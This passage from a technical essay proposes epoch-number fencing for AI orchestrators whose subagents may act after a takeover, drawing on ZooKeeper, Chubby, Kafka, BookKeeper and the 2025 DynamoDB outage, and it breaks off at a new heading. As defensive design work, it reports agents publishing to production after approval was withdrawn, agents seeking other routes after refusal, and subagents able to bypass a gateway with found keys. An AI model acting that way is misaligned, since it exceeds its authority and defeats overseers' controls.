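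None of the systems above assigns numbers to workers that start other workers. The scheme below is a proposal modelled on ZooKeeper's pair, not an established practice.

The third subagent to hold A's task in run 8 carries the pair (8,3), and so do its helpers. A resource compares the first numbers of two pairs and uses the second only to break a tie, so (7,9) is lower than (8,1), which is lower than (8,3). Any two pairs have a definite order, so the proof for single numbers also works for pairs. The orchestrator issues the second number because a counter inside A would disappear if A crashed. The orchestrator can keep this counter in memory and restart it from 1 in every run. If the orchestrator crashes, the first number becomes 9 in the next run, and (9,1) is higher than any pair from run 8.

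Comparing pairs in order is enough for a resource that only one task writes to, such as a branch reserved for A. It fails when siblings share a resource. Suppose A is the third holder of its task, B is the first holder of its own, and both write to the same results database. After A writes with (8,3), the database refuses B's write with (8,1), although B is the rightful holder of its task. A common counter would not help, because if B had (8,4), the database would refuse A's writes after B's first one.

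Siblings therefore need separate counters, and the shared resource needs a mark for the run and another for each task. It accepts a request only if the run number is at least the run's mark and the pair is at least the task's mark:

| Request | Pair | Run's mark | Task's mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's third holder writes | (8,3) | 8 | (8,2) | accepted |
| B's first holder writes | (8,1) | 8 | (8,1) | accepted |
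| A's second holder writes late | (8,2) | 8 | (8,3) | refused |
| Run 9 gives A's task to a new subagent, which writes | (9,1) | 8 | (8,3) | accepted |
| B's holder from run 8 writes again | (8,1) | 9 | (8,1) | refused |

The table shows the marks just before each request. In the last row, the write passes against B's own mark but fails against the run's mark, so the resource rejects it. The resource must check both marks, update them and write in one atomic step.

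If A's helpers can also be replaced one at a time, their tasks need a third number and another set of marks. It is usually simpler to give helpers no access to shared resources and let A write for them.

### When to raise the number

A restarted orchestrator should always take a new epoch number. Burrows writes that a newly elected Chubby master first picks a new epoch number, then rejects calls that carry an older one. This keeps it from answering an old packet meant for a previous master, even if that master ran on the same machine.

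Chubby also sends the new number back with the rejection, and a healthy client retries with it. This works for a lock service because its database preserves sessions and locks when the master changes. Doing the same for subagents would defeat the purpose, because A could request epoch number 8 and keep following run 7's instructions with run 8's authority.

Within a run, the orchestrator has to decide when a silent subagent has lost its task. Orchestrators commonly use a lease for this, and a lease that is too short shuts out healthy subagents. Timeouts from older systems are a poor guide because a language model can spend longer than they allow on a single answer, without returning any output until it finishes. Raft's example timeout is a fraction of a second. Chubby by default extends a client's session by 12 seconds at a time and allows another 45 seconds after the session has lapsed by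 the client's estimate.

*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) reports this failure in a system where agents share documents through a central service. To change a document, an agent takes an exclusive lease on it, which lasts 30 seconds by default. If the finished change doesn't arrive in time, the service treats the agent as crashed, restores the last saved version and releases the document. In tests on slowed-down cloud machines, the model provider sometimes took more than 20 seconds to respond, so two such responses in a row would outlast the default lease. The service consistently threw away valid changes because the lease ran out while the model was still generating.

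Parakhin's paper shows that the problem occurs but not how often, because it gives no failure rate and its simulations leave out the time a model takes to respond. Parakhin calls the existing advice on lease length heuristic. A principled rule would require the distribution of model response times, which the paper does not have.

One remedy is to have the program around the model renew the lease while the model generates. Chubby's client library renews sessions this way automatically. But renewal then shows only that the program is running. A subagent stuck in a loop would keep its task forever, so the orchestrator must also limit how long a subagent can go without real progress.

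Marcus' *Resilience and Task Recovery System* describes a different approach. Marcus runs coding agents in parallel and renews an agent's lease whenever the agent calls one of its tools. Leases last 60 to 120 seconds, depending on the task's progress, plus a grace period of 15 to 30 seconds. When a lease expires, Marcus takes the task away only if the agent has been silent for more than 1.5 times the median gap between its progress updates. An agent that usually reports every three minutes can therefore be silent for four and a half minutes before it loses the task.

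Marcus can still wrongly drop the lease of an agent that has started an unusually long step. When that agent next reports progress, Marcus recreates its lease. By then another agent may have taken the task, and the design has no epoch number to make the first agent stop. Each agent works on its own branch, so they don't overwrite each other's files, but both may do the same work.

With a fence in place, expiring a lease too early wastes work but doesn't corrupt data, so choosing a lease length means weighing repeated work against delay. Suppose a silent subagent is still working with probability q, that replacing it would then throw away L minutes of work, and that a working subagent would report within another d minutes. If a minute of delay is as bad as a minute of repeated work, replacing the subagent now loses qL minutes on average, while waiting loses (1 − q)d. If q is 20%, L is 40 and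 d is 5, replacing loses 8 minutes and waiting loses 4, so the orchestrator should wait. If the subagent had done only 5 minutes of work, replacing it would lose 1 minute, so the orchestrator should replace it at once.

By this reasoning, a subagent should get a longer lease the more unsaved work it has. Marcus does the opposite near the end of a task, cutting the lease from 120 seconds to 60 once the agent reports more than 75% progress, to catch final stalls quickly. This wastes less work than it might seem, because the next agent merges whatever the previous one committed to its branch, and only uncommitted work is lost. An orchestrator can therefore use shorter leases if it makes its subagents commit often.

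Replacing a subagent too early has different consequences when the resource cannot check numbers. Most mail services cannot, so a customer may receive the same email twice. For such servers, Chubby offers a lock-delay. If a lock's holder fails or becomes unreachable, Chubby prevents anyone else from taking the lock for a period that the client chooses, up to one minute. Burrows calls this imperfect but sufficient for everyday delays and restarts. A minute is long enough for most delayed packets to arrive, but a subagent that has spent five minutes composing an email may send it after the delay has ended.

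## How a shared resource checks the number

An epoch number protects a resource only if the resource compares it with the high-water mark in the same atomic step as the write. A subagent that checks its own number first can still pause between the check and the write, like the lease holders in Kleppmann's post. A check by the orchestrator when it hands out a task comes even earlier. Jarmak notes that such a check relies on the scheduler's information about which workers are alive, and the failure has made that information wrong. In the demonstration programs from etcd, the storage program makes the comparison.

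In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), one program ran 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, such as restarting a job or revoking a role, on a PostgreSQL database while a second program changed the data. When the first program read a row, checked it and then wrote in a separate statement, 45.5% of its attempts ended in an unsafe write, the same rate as with no check at all. When the check was part of the write statement, none of 3,520 attempts ended in an unsafe write. The experiment forced the second program to act between the check and the write, so these results don't measure how often that race occurs in practice. The atomic check was fast, taking a median of 0.10 milliseconds to compare version numbers.

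### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

A check made too early contributed to a long outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on October 19 and 20, 2025. Many AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into machine addresses.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that keep these DNS records up to date. The DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the machines that should answer under each name. The DNS Enactor applies the plans, and three copies of it run independently so that the failure of one doesn't stop updates. Before an Enactor starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. The outage began as follows:

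1. One Enactor picks up a plan, finds that it is newer than the last one, and starts to work through the endpoints, the names it has to update.
2. It meets unusually long delays and has to retry several endpoints. Meanwhile the Planner produces many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor picks up one of the newer plans and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
4. The faster Enactor starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
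5. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and writes its old plan over the new one. It doesn't repeat the check from step 1.
6. The clean-up deletes the old plan, which is now in use, and all the addresses for the endpoint disappear.

The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored the DNS records two hours and 37 minutes after the failure. The event lasted about fourteen and a half hours because other services took longer to recover. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each physical server, and many of these leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. EC2 then had so many leases to re-establish that the attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries added to the queue.

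The plans were already ordered, and each endpoint update ran as a transaction, but the comparison happened outside it. If each endpoint's record had contained the generation of the last plan applied, and the transaction had refused any lower generation, step 5 would have failed and the clean-up would have deleted a plan that was not in use. A subagent can make the same mistake as the delayed Enactor if it confirms that its run is current at the start of a task and pushes its work an hour later.

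### The check in four kinds of resource

**A database row.** Suppose the job's budget is a row in a table, and subagent A of epoch 7 has read version 41 of it. A's request can include both a version check and an epoch check:

```sql
UPDATE budget
SET spent = 130, version = 42, epoch = 7
WHERE job = 'repository' AND version = 41 AND epoch <= 7;
```

The condition `version = 41` is true only if nobody has changed the row since A read it. The condition `epoch <= 7` is the fencing rule, with the `epoch` column as the high-water mark. If either condition is false, the database updates no rows. SQL doesn't treat that as an error, so the calling program has to check the number of rows updated.

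A condition on the row being written is atomic with the write, but Zheng and colleagues note that a check on other rows needs coordination with whatever writes them. This matters if one row holds the mark for a whole job. If the issuer's `jobs` table is in the same database, a transaction can lock the job's row, confirm that the epoch is still 7, and then write to the budget. A new run can't raise the epoch while the transaction holds the lock. Once the new run has raised it to 8, every later write from epoch 7 fails, even if the new run hasn't sent the resource a request yet.

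Amazon's S3 stores whole files, called objects, under names. A writer can attach a precondition to a request, which S3 checks instead of comparing epoch numbers. AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* describes two. With `If-None-Match`, the write succeeds only if no object of that name exists. With `If-Match`, it succeeds only if the object still has the ETag that the writer gives, a string that reflects the object's content. Otherwise S3 returns error 412.

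S3 checks the precondition at the end of a long upload. If A spends ten minutes uploading a large file in parts and its replacement writes the object in the meantime, A's conditional request to complete the upload fails. Since November 2024, the owner of a storage area can also require writers to include a precondition (AWS, *Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations*, 2024).

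S3's ETags and conditional writes are enough to build a fence. Each object's content includes the epoch number of the run that last wrote it, and run 8 begins by rewriting the object with an 8. The program around each subagent reads the object, stops if the number is higher than its own, and otherwise makes its write conditional on the ETag it just read. If run 8 rewrites the object between an older subagent's read and write, the ETag changes and S3 refuses the older subagent's write. The number has to be in the content because the ETag of an ordinary upload is a checksum of the content, so rewriting the same bytes would not change it.

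This fence relies on the sender's program to compare the epochs. It stops a delayed program that follows the procedure, but not an agent that has the storage key and writes from a command line.

**A Git branch.** In Git, the version-control program, a branch is a reference, a name that points to one saved state of the code. The manual for Git describes a command, `update-ref`, that takes the new state and optionally the old one, and moves the branch only if it still points to the old one. The command can also process several instructions together, and Git performs either all of them or none. The instruction `verify` checks a reference without changing it, which makes an epoch check possible:

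```
update refs/heads/fix-login <new commit> <old commit>
verify refs/fences/repository <object containing 7>
```

The second reference is the high-water mark. Run 8 takes over by pointing it at an object that contains 8, and from then on the `verify` line fails for A and Git changes nothing. Because `verify` tests for equality, run 8 must move the reference before its own pushes can succeed. The command runs on the machine that holds the repository, so a subagent elsewhere needs a service on that machine to run it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, built a release service on the same principle, but its reference records an approval instead of an epoch.

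Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines, keeps a record of each object it manages, such as a test server. The record has a `resourceVersion`, which changes at every write, and a `uid`, which identifies one particular object even if a later one has the same name. A request can include either as a precondition. Suppose A tries to delete a server it created called `tests`, but run 8 has already deleted that server and created another with the same name. If A's request gives only the name, Kubernetes deletes the new server, but if it also gives the old `uid`, the request fails.

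Storing an epoch number in the record isn't enough to block stale subagents. A stale subagent that reads the record, changes one field and sends the whole record back also sends back the current number it just read. In Kubernetes, administrators can write admission policies that check each request before the change is stored, and these policies can use the name of the account that sent the request. If each run has its own account, a policy can require the number in the new record to match the sender's account and be no lower than the number already stored.

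The same danger exists wherever a language model writes the number. Zheng and colleagues took 3,456 proposed actions from three small models and compared the version number each model wrote with the one the surrounding program recorded. Checks that used the model's number let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, while checks that used the program's number let through none. Phi-4-mini, the worst of the three, wrote a different number from the one it was shown in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes that number happened to match the row's version after the change, so the check passed. The program that runs a subagent should therefore attach the epoch number, and the model should have no way to set it.

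### Why a version check does not stop a stale subagent

A version number identifies the data a writer has read, while an epoch number identifies the authority it writes under. Suppose A read version 41 of a shared branch and is adding a login page to it. Run 8 has since decided to drop the page, and A's replacement has pushed version 42, which removes the unfinished code.

A now tries to push a change based on version 41. The version check refuses it because the branch is at version 42. Most coding agents would then fetch the latest version, merge their edit into it and try again. A's second request gives the current version, 42, so the version check accepts it and the push restores the login page. A has read the latest code but is still following run 7's plan. An epoch check would refuse both requests.

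A version check doesn't stop a stale agent from writing if nobody else has changed the file since the agent read it. *The write your agents lost*, Vlad's post about the software library agent-coherence, describes an agent that stalls overnight, loses its lock to a recovery program, and writes hours later. To catch such writes, the library raises an ownership epoch each time it reclaims a lock and checks the epoch in the same step as the write. Its guarantees cover only writers that go through a single coordinator on one host.

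Epoch checks do not detect conflicts between subagents of the same run. The last row of this table shows such a conflict, where a sibling has written version 42. This table applies to a resource that has already received the number 8.

| Writer | Version read | Version now | Epoch | Version check | Epoch check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with old data | 41 | 42 | 7 | refuses | refuses |
| A, after reading again | 42 | 42 | 7 | accepts | refuses |
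| A, when nobody else has written | 41 | 41 | 7 | accepts | refuses |
| A's replacement, with old data | 41 | 42 | 8 | refuses | accepts |

Git's `--force-with-lease` option is a common example of the second row. It overwrites a branch on a server only if the branch is still where the user's local records place it. (It has no time limit, so it isn't a lease in the sense used here.) Git's manual warns that any program that fetches in the background defeats this protection, because the fetch updates the local records even if the user hasn't looked at the changes. McCutchen (2017), in *Tools that do an automatic fetch defeat "git push --force-with-lease"*, reported that Visual Studio Code fetched every three minutes by default, which left the option hardly safer than a plain forced overwrite. An agent's tools can defeat the check in the same way if they refresh the data automatically before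 each write.

Santos-Grueiro tested what happens when authority ends but the data stays the same. Agents fixed old bugs in a real software project and then tried to publish the result to production. After each agent had read its approval, the experiment withdrew it without notice. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published without authority in all 12 attempts when the service checked only the state of the repository, and in none when it also checked the approval in the same transaction. The second result follows from the design, since the service refuses unauthorized requests whatever the model does. In 11 of the 12 refused attempts, the agent went on to publish to a staging site, which was allowed because the instructions named staging as a fallback and a separate approval covered it. But agents often try another route after a refusal, so a fence has to cover every route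 to the resource.

Version checks also refuse a write after any change to the row, even a harmless one. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, when a change left the planned action safe, the version check still blocked the action 80% of the time, while a condition on the specific facts that made it safe never did. One refusal can make an agent repeat minutes of work. A resource can pair the epoch check with either a version check or a condition on specific facts, depending on the data. Zheng and colleagues also test a "global epoch", but that number rises with every change in the database and doesn't track who has authority.

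### A gateway in front of the resource

Most mail providers and other outside services have no field for an epoch number. The transaction system for agents in *Cordon* (2026) counts an external effect as committed once it is dispatched. The last chance to check the number is therefore just before the request leaves. A gateway, which is a service that all requests to a resource must pass through, can make this check on the resource's behalf. In the repository example, only the gateway has a key to the mail provider's service. Subagent C has a credential for the gateway, and that credential is tied to epoch 7. The gateway compares that 7 with its own high-water mark and either forwards the email or refuses it.

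This assumes that no other route exists. If C can find the mail key in a configuration file, or has a browser logged in to the mail account, it can bypass the gateway. The gateway must also recognise a resource under all its names. *LeaseGuard* (2026) describes a broker that controls what privileged agents may do to files and processes. The broker identifies the real target of every request before it looks up the lease, and refuses any target it can't identify. Otherwise an agent could reach a protected file through a shortcut with a different name.

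A gateway that runs as several copies needs one shared set of marks. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes several gateway workers that share a database. Each worker checks the credential and the epoch's status and records the admitted call in one transaction. If the database is unavailable, the gateway stops forwarding calls. In that design an epoch belongs to one deployment of a tool, but the same arrangement works for runs.

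A gateway can't make its check atomic with the effect. Suppose C's email passes the gateway at 11:59:58 under epoch 7, but the connection to the mail provider then stalls. Run 8 raises the gateway's mark at noon. The connection recovers at 12:00:20, and the provider accepts the email. The gateway applied the rule correctly, but the customer still gets an email from the old run after the takeover.

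One way to deal with this is to drain the old epoch. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, a retiring epoch admits no new calls and is fully retired only once all admitted calls have finished and none remain uncertain. An orchestrator could wait in the same way before it sends any email under epoch 8. The wait has no fixed limit, since a provider may never reply. In that case, somebody must decide whether to go ahead without knowing if the old call took effect, which the mark can't show. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) uses an epoch only to fence off old requests, never as evidence that an earlier effect did not happen, so the new run has to investigate such effects separately.

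### Credentials that end with the run

Many outside services let a customer create several access keys and revoke each one separately. An orchestrator can use this as a rough epoch check. It gives run 7's subagents one key and run 8's another, and a supervising program revokes the first key at the takeover. The service then refuses run 7's requests when they arrive, even if they were delayed on the way. A gateway can do the same on its own connection to the mail provider. If it forwards epoch 7's emails with one key and epoch 8's with another, revoking the first key also stops the email that stalled behind the gateway, as long as the provider hasn't yet accepted it.

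The method assumes that the service checks every request against an up-to-date list of keys and that no key is shared between runs. A record of which keys exist must be stored outside the orchestrator's memory, which the crash erases. The record must include keys that subagents created for their own helpers.

How long an old credential keeps working depends on its type. Some services accept signed tokens that they can verify without contacting the issuer, and such a token usually works until it expires. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compared several methods in a simulation of an agent that performs 100 operations per unit of time:

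| Method | Limit on operations after revocation | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The token expires after 60 units | speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| The issuer notifies everyone, with a delay of 5 units | speed × network delay | 500 |
| The token allows 50 operations, then needs renewal | 50 | 50 |

The simulation adds little evidence because its results follow directly from the formulas, but the formulas are useful for choosing a method. A limit on the number of operations works best against a fast agent, but it sets no time limit, and many subagents are slow. If C sends three emails a day, a token for 50 operations would last more than two weeks, so such a token should also expire after a short time.

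For services that the orchestrator's owner controls, Santos-Grueiro proposes a narrower credential called a reservation. It permits one exact change, works once, and expires after a time τ. The resource uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. Withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel an existing reservation, so the old run can still use it until it expires. Santos-Grueiro proved that if every clock is within ε of a common time, this can happen no later than τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. With a lifetime of 30 seconds and clocks accurate to one second, a new run needs to wait only 32 seconds after it stops new reservations for the old one, whereas the gateway's drain has no such limit.

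### Stopping the old worker

Cluster administrators have long used a cruder method, node fencing, which stops a suspect machine or cuts it off before another takes over its work. One form, STONITH ("shoot the other node in the head"), switches off the machine's power. For a subagent, the equivalent is to destroy its sandbox (the isolated container or virtual machine it runs in) or block the sandbox's network access.

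Destroying A's sandbox needs no cooperation from the resource or the subagent, but the new run needs confirmation that the sandbox is gone. If the command to destroy it times out, A may still be running, and the new run has to wait or call in a person. Destroying the sandbox also stops only what is running inside it, so a test job that A launched on a cloud service will continue, as will a helper in a different sandbox. Requests that A has already sent can still arrive, just as they can after a crash.

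A storage reservation blocks the failed machine at the disk, and is unrelated to the reservations that Santos-Grueiro proposes. Under SCSI-3, a standard for shared disks, each machine registers a key with the disk, and a surviving machine can remove the failed machine's key. The disk then refuses the failed machine's writes, including any sent before the removal that arrive after it. A variant of the removal command also aborts queued writes, but completed writes remain.

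The disk's check applies to a whole machine. If A shares a machine with subagents of the current run, removing the machine's key blocks them from the disk too, so each run needs its own machines. Both forms of node fencing stop good work along with bad. If B is five hours into a test run when the orchestrator crashes, destroying its sandbox loses the results, while a fence on the repository would let B finish and report.

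### Keeping the mark through restarts and deletions

A high-water mark in a database column or a Git reference survives a restart along with the data. A gateway is more likely to lose its marks, because simple gateways keep them only in memory.

A gateway should therefore save a new mark to disk before it forwards the first request that carries it. If it crashes between these two steps, the mark is 8 and no request has gone out, which is harmless. If it forwarded the request first, a crash before the save would leave the mark at 7 with the request already sent. Alternatively, the gateway can ask the issuer for the current epoch each time it starts and forward nothing until it gets an answer.

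As a third option, a gateway that has lost its marks can stay closed until every credential from before the restart has expired. Redlock's documentation recommends a similar delay for a crashed Redis server, and Kleppmann objected that the delay depends on measuring time reasonably accurately.

Restoring a database from a backup made during run 7 also restores the old mark, so the database accepts A's writes again. The operator should set the mark to the issuer's current number before letting any requests in.

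A mark can also be lost when somebody deletes the thing that contains it. Suppose run 8 deletes an S3 object that the job no longer needs. If A then writes the object again with `If-None-Match`, the write succeeds, according to AWS's documentation, because no current object has that name. The 8 was deleted with the object, so A's program has nothing to compare with. Similarly, a late push can recreate a branch that the new run has merged and removed. The mark should therefore be stored separately from the items it protects, for example in one row for the whole job.

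### Jobs that span several resources

Because each resource has its own mark, a new run can't raise them all at once. Suppose A has to push a fix and then set a ticket to done in a separate tracker. Run 8 raises the repository's mark at 12:00 and the tracker's at 12:03. A's push at 12:01 fails, but its program ignores the error and sets the ticket to done at 12:02. The tracker accepts the change, so the ticket is listed as done even though the fix isn't in the code.

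If all the data is in one database, one mark and one transaction solve the problem. Git can also verify the fence and move several branches in one transaction, although a program that reads the branches during the update may see only some of them moved. For separate services, one gateway in front of all of them can keep one mark for the whole job, so that A loses access to the repository, the tracker and the mail provider together. The gateway cannot stop requests it has already forwarded, and if it fails, all work on the job stops.

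*Atomix* (2026) groups an agent's tool calls into a transaction. The system records which resources the transaction reads and what effects it may produce. It commits the transaction only when, under the orchestrator's rules, no earlier work is outstanding on any of those resources. Until then, it holds back irreversible effects, such as emails. If the system also compared epoch numbers at the commit, a takeover before that point would stop all the held effects together.

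After the commit, the effects still go to separate services as separate requests. A crash between those requests can leave the ticket closed but the email unsent. The new run then has to send the email, just as it has to complete the half-finished rename.

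## The order of steps when an orchestrator takes over

A restarted orchestrator should take over in this order:

1. Obtain a higher epoch number from the issuer, which saves it permanently.
2. Install the number at every resource or gateway that the old run could reach.
3. Wait for requests that those resources have already accepted to finish, and record any that don't finish in time as unknown.
4. Read the current state of the work from the resources.
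5. Decide what to do about each outstanding subagent.
6. Dispatch new work.

The list generalizes the takeover procedures of several storage and messaging systems that were not designed for AI agents. Steps 1 to 4 need no judgement, so ordinary code should run them before the language model gets its first prompt.

### What goes wrong in another order

In the repository example, run 7 has crashed while A renames a function, B runs the tests and C emails customers.

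If the new orchestrator starts raising marks to 8 before the issuer has saved that number, and then pauses, its replacement also gets 8. When the first orchestrator resumes, both pass every check.

Suppose the repository records the new number but the mail gateway is down during step 2. When the gateway comes back, its mark is still 7, so it forwards C's emails. Run 8 should keep trying to reach the gateway and start no work that involves customers until the gateway has recorded the new number. In the meantime, it can go ahead with the code if the code and the emails don't depend on each other.

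If run 8 waits for old requests to finish before it raises the marks, the wait may never end, because A and C keep sending new ones. If it doesn't wait at all, it may read the mail provider's log while one of C's emails is stalled between the gateway and the provider. The log doesn't list that email yet, so run 8 has it sent again and the customer gets two copies.

If the new orchestrator reads the resources before the fence is in place, an update can be lost, as with the job's budget. It also has to read the resources themselves, because the checkpoint may be out of date. A checkpoint saved before the rename describes three untouched files, even though A has already changed two of them.

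If run 8 dispatches new work before deciding what to do about B, it can start a five-hour test run and then discover that B is ten minutes from finishing one on the same code. No fence prevents this, because running tests twice doesn't write to a shared resource. Run 8 also has to wait until after step 4 to decide about B, because it can't judge B's report without knowing which version of the code is current.

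The main reason to dispatch the new run's subagents last is that they carry the current number, so every resource accepts their requests, including those based on incomplete information about the job.

This order also makes a second crash easy to handle. Before step 6, run 8 only raises marks, waits and reads, so if it crashes before then, run 9 can start again at step 1 with no new subagents to track down. Repairs, such as finishing A's rename, count as new work and belong in step 6.

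### Fencing a majority of copies, then reading

HDFS, the file system of the data-processing software Hadoop, spreads files over many machines but keeps their index on one, the NameNode, with another NameNode on standby. The active NameNode records each change to the index in an edit log. In the Quorum Journal Manager, several servers called JournalNodes each hold a copy of that log, and a change is committed once a majority have stored it.

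Cloudera's *Quorum-based Journaling in CDH4.1* (2012) describes how a standby NameNode takes over. The standby generates a higher epoch number and sends it to all the JournalNodes. Each JournalNode compares the number with its "promised epoch", the highest epoch number it has accepted so far, and records the new number if it is higher. Once a majority have recorded it, the old NameNode can no longer commit anything, because each commit also needs a majority. According to Cloudera's *JournalNodes*, each JournalNode keeps the promised epoch in a file, so it survives a restart.

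The new NameNode deals with the changes its predecessor left pending only after that. It queries the JournalNodes for what they hold, proposes one version of the unfinished part of the log, and sends them the command to finalize it once a majority have accepted. Lipcon, who developed the protocol, matched the query and the proposal to the two phases of Paxos.

The protocol also handles one takeover interrupting another. If another NameNode installs a higher epoch before the first one's proposal reaches the JournalNodes, they reject the proposal. If it installs the epoch afterwards, it finds the proposal when it queries the JournalNodes for what they have stored.

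In step 2, an orchestrator must install the number at every resource. A majority is enough for JournalNodes because they are copies of one log and every write needs most of them. The repository, the results database and the mail gateway are separate resources, and C needs only the gateway, so it could still send email if the number were installed only at the other two.

A fenced NameNode gets an error message about an outdated epoch. Apache Hadoop's *Make QJM epoch-related errors more understandable*, an open improvement request, reports that such messages confused users and proposes adding that another NameNode has probably taken over. A clear message matters at least as much for AI subagents, since an agent that gets an unexplained error may try to work around it. The refusal sent to A should state that a newer run is in charge and that A should stop.

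Apache BookKeeper, a storage service for logs, follows almost the same order. It divides a log into segments called ledgers, each with a single writer, and stores them on servers called bookies. Apache BookKeeper's *The BookKeeper protocol* describes what happens when a new writer takes over a ledger:

1. It marks the ledger as "in recovery" in a central record.
2. It sends a fence message to the bookies, and each bookie saves the fenced state to disk.
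3. It finds the last entry, copying the entries it reads to all the bookies that should hold them.
4. It closes the ledger permanently at that entry.

A writer sends each entry to a group of Qw bookies, and the entry counts as stored once Qa of them have acknowledged it. The fence is complete when (Qw − Qa) + 1 bookies in every such group have replied. At most Qa − 1 bookies in a group are then unfenced, so the old writer can't get the Qa acknowledgements it needs to store a new entry. With Qw = 3 and Qa = 2, the new writer needs two replies from each group, which leaves at most one bookie that can still acknowledge the old writer's entries.

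However, that bookie can still store an entry from the old writer. The old writer's client then gets the error "LedgerFenced", which Apache BookKeeper says to treat like a timeout, because the entry may or may not have been written. A resource with a single mark changes nothing when it refuses a request, but a refusal from a resource with several copies can leave it unclear whether the change was made. Run 8 should therefore check for the change, even if A's program has logged a failure.

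Until March 2021, BookKeeper had a gap in this procedure. The fence messages carried a fencing flag, but the reads in step 3 did not. The following sequence, with Qw = 3 and Qa = 2, shows how that could lose data:

1. The old writer sends entry 10 to three bookies. Bookie 1 stores it, while the network delays the other two messages.
2. The new writer's fence messages reach bookies 1 and 2, which is enough.
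3. The new writer asks for entry 10. Bookies 2 and 3 reply that they don't have it. The new writer concludes that the entry never reached two bookies and closes the ledger at entry 9.
4. The delayed message reaches bookie 3, which has no fence and stores the entry. The old writer now has two acknowledgements and tells its client that entry 10 is safe.

The client has a confirmation for an entry that no reader will see. A formal model of the protocol in the specification language TLA+ revealed the fault. *Add fencing to recovery reads to avoid data loss issue* (Vanlightly, 2021) added the flag to the reads, so that a bookie that answers one also stops accepting entries from the old writer. An orchestrator can do the same by sending its epoch number with every read in step 4. A copy of the gateway that missed step 2 then raises its mark before it answers.

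BookKeeper leaves the choice of a leader to another service. Its documentation calls this "leader suggestion", because several machines may try to act as leader at once. A machine that takes over a log must fence the log's last two ledgers, since the old leader may have been writing to one while adding the next. The new leader then creates a ledger and adds it to the log's list with a compare-and-set, and must not serve any writes until this succeeds. If another machine has changed the list, the new leader starts again from the beginning.

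Step 2 needs a rule similar to the one about two ledgers. When run 7 crashed, it may have been creating a branch or a mailing list that isn't in its last checkpoint. A list of resources taken from that checkpoint would omit it. Each run should therefore register every new resource with the issuer's database before any subagent uses it.

### Finishing the old run's transactions

A producer is a program that writes messages to Apache Kafka. It can group messages into a transaction, which Kafka commits or aborts as a whole. It also has a transactional ID that stays the same when the program restarts, so Kafka can recognise the new process as a replacement for the old one.

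In Apache Kafka's *KIP-447 Producer scalability for exactly once semantics*, the producer first registers its ID at startup. During registration, Kafka's transaction coordinator fences any older producer with the same ID and makes sure that earlier transactions complete. The program then fetches its position in the input, the point up to which the previous process had handled messages. An open transaction could still change that position, so reading it earlier might make the program repeat work.

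An early version of Apache Kafka's transaction coordinator got the first two steps wrong. *TransactinoCoordinator does not bump epoch when aborting open transactions* reports that the coordinator aborted the old producer's open transaction without first raising the epoch, so the old producer was never fenced. Developers rated the bug a blocker and fixed it. The same mistake in the repository would be to delete A's half-finished branch but leave the mark at 7. A's next push would then create the branch again.

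Kafka must also prevent a fenced producer from getting a new epoch and resuming work. Apache Kafka's *KIP-360 Improve reliability of idempotent transactional producer* lets a producer send the epoch it holds when it requests a higher one, and the coordinator grants the request only if that epoch is still current. The condition `epoch = 7` in the issuer's database statement likewise prevents run 7's orchestrator from getting a new epoch if it resumes after a long pause and its epoch is no longer current.

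### Why Kafka now raises the number with every transaction

Raising the epoch only at restart left a gap that Jepsen caught in a test. Apache Kafka's *A delayed EndTxn message can cause aborted read, lost writes, atomicity violation* reconstructs the sequence from logs and captured network traffic. A single producer ran three transactions under one epoch:

1. In the first transaction, the producer wrote a record and sent a commit message to server n3. The reply was slow, so the client library automatically sent a second commit message to server n4, which succeeded.
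2. The producer ran a second transaction and aborted it.
3. In the third transaction, the producer wrote the value 424. The first commit message then finally reached n3, which committed the transaction in progress.
4. The producer wrote the values 926 and 927, which Kafka treated as the start of another transaction, and then aborted.

The producer had aborted the whole third transaction, but 424 became permanent and readers saw it 15 times, while 926 and 927 disappeared. No process had restarted. The late commit message carried the right producer ID and the current epoch, so fencing did not block it. Jepsen's *Bufstream 0.1.0*, a report on a Kafka-compatible system, attributes lost writes and split transactions to missing ordering rules in Kafka's protocol, so other compatible systems presumably have the same fault.

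Apache Kafka's *KIP-890 Transactions Server Side Defense* protects against late messages from earlier transactions by raising the epoch after every commit or abort. The producer ID and epoch together then identify one transaction, so a late message carries a lower epoch than the current transaction. According to Apache Kafka's *Transaction Protocol*, this protection requires version 4.0 or later of both the Kafka server and the producer's client library. For older clients, the server checks only that some transaction is open, so it can still accept a late message once the next transaction has started.

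The epoch has only 16 bits, and this uses up epoch numbers much faster than restarts do. When they run out, the coordinator gives the producer a new ID and starts the epoch again at 0.

A follow-up proposal, Apache Kafka's *KIP-1228 Add Transaction Version to WriteTxnMarkersRequest*, tightens the epoch check for the marker that ends a transaction. The coordinator raises the epoch before it writes this marker, so a valid marker always has a higher epoch than the records before it. Under the new rule, a server refuses a marker whose epoch equals the current one, because the marker must be late or a duplicate. The server still accepts ordinary records whose epoch is at least the current one.

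An orchestrator's own messages can also arrive late. Suppose the mail gateway holds C's emails until the orchestrator sends a release. In run 8, the orchestrator sends a release for the first batch, gets no reply and sends it again. The second attempt works. C then starts another batch, and the delayed first release arrives when half of that batch is ready. The gateway sends those emails before anybody has checked them. Both batches belong to run 8, so the run number can't show that the release was meant for the first one. Each batch needs its own number, and the release must include it.

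### Taking over a half-finished update

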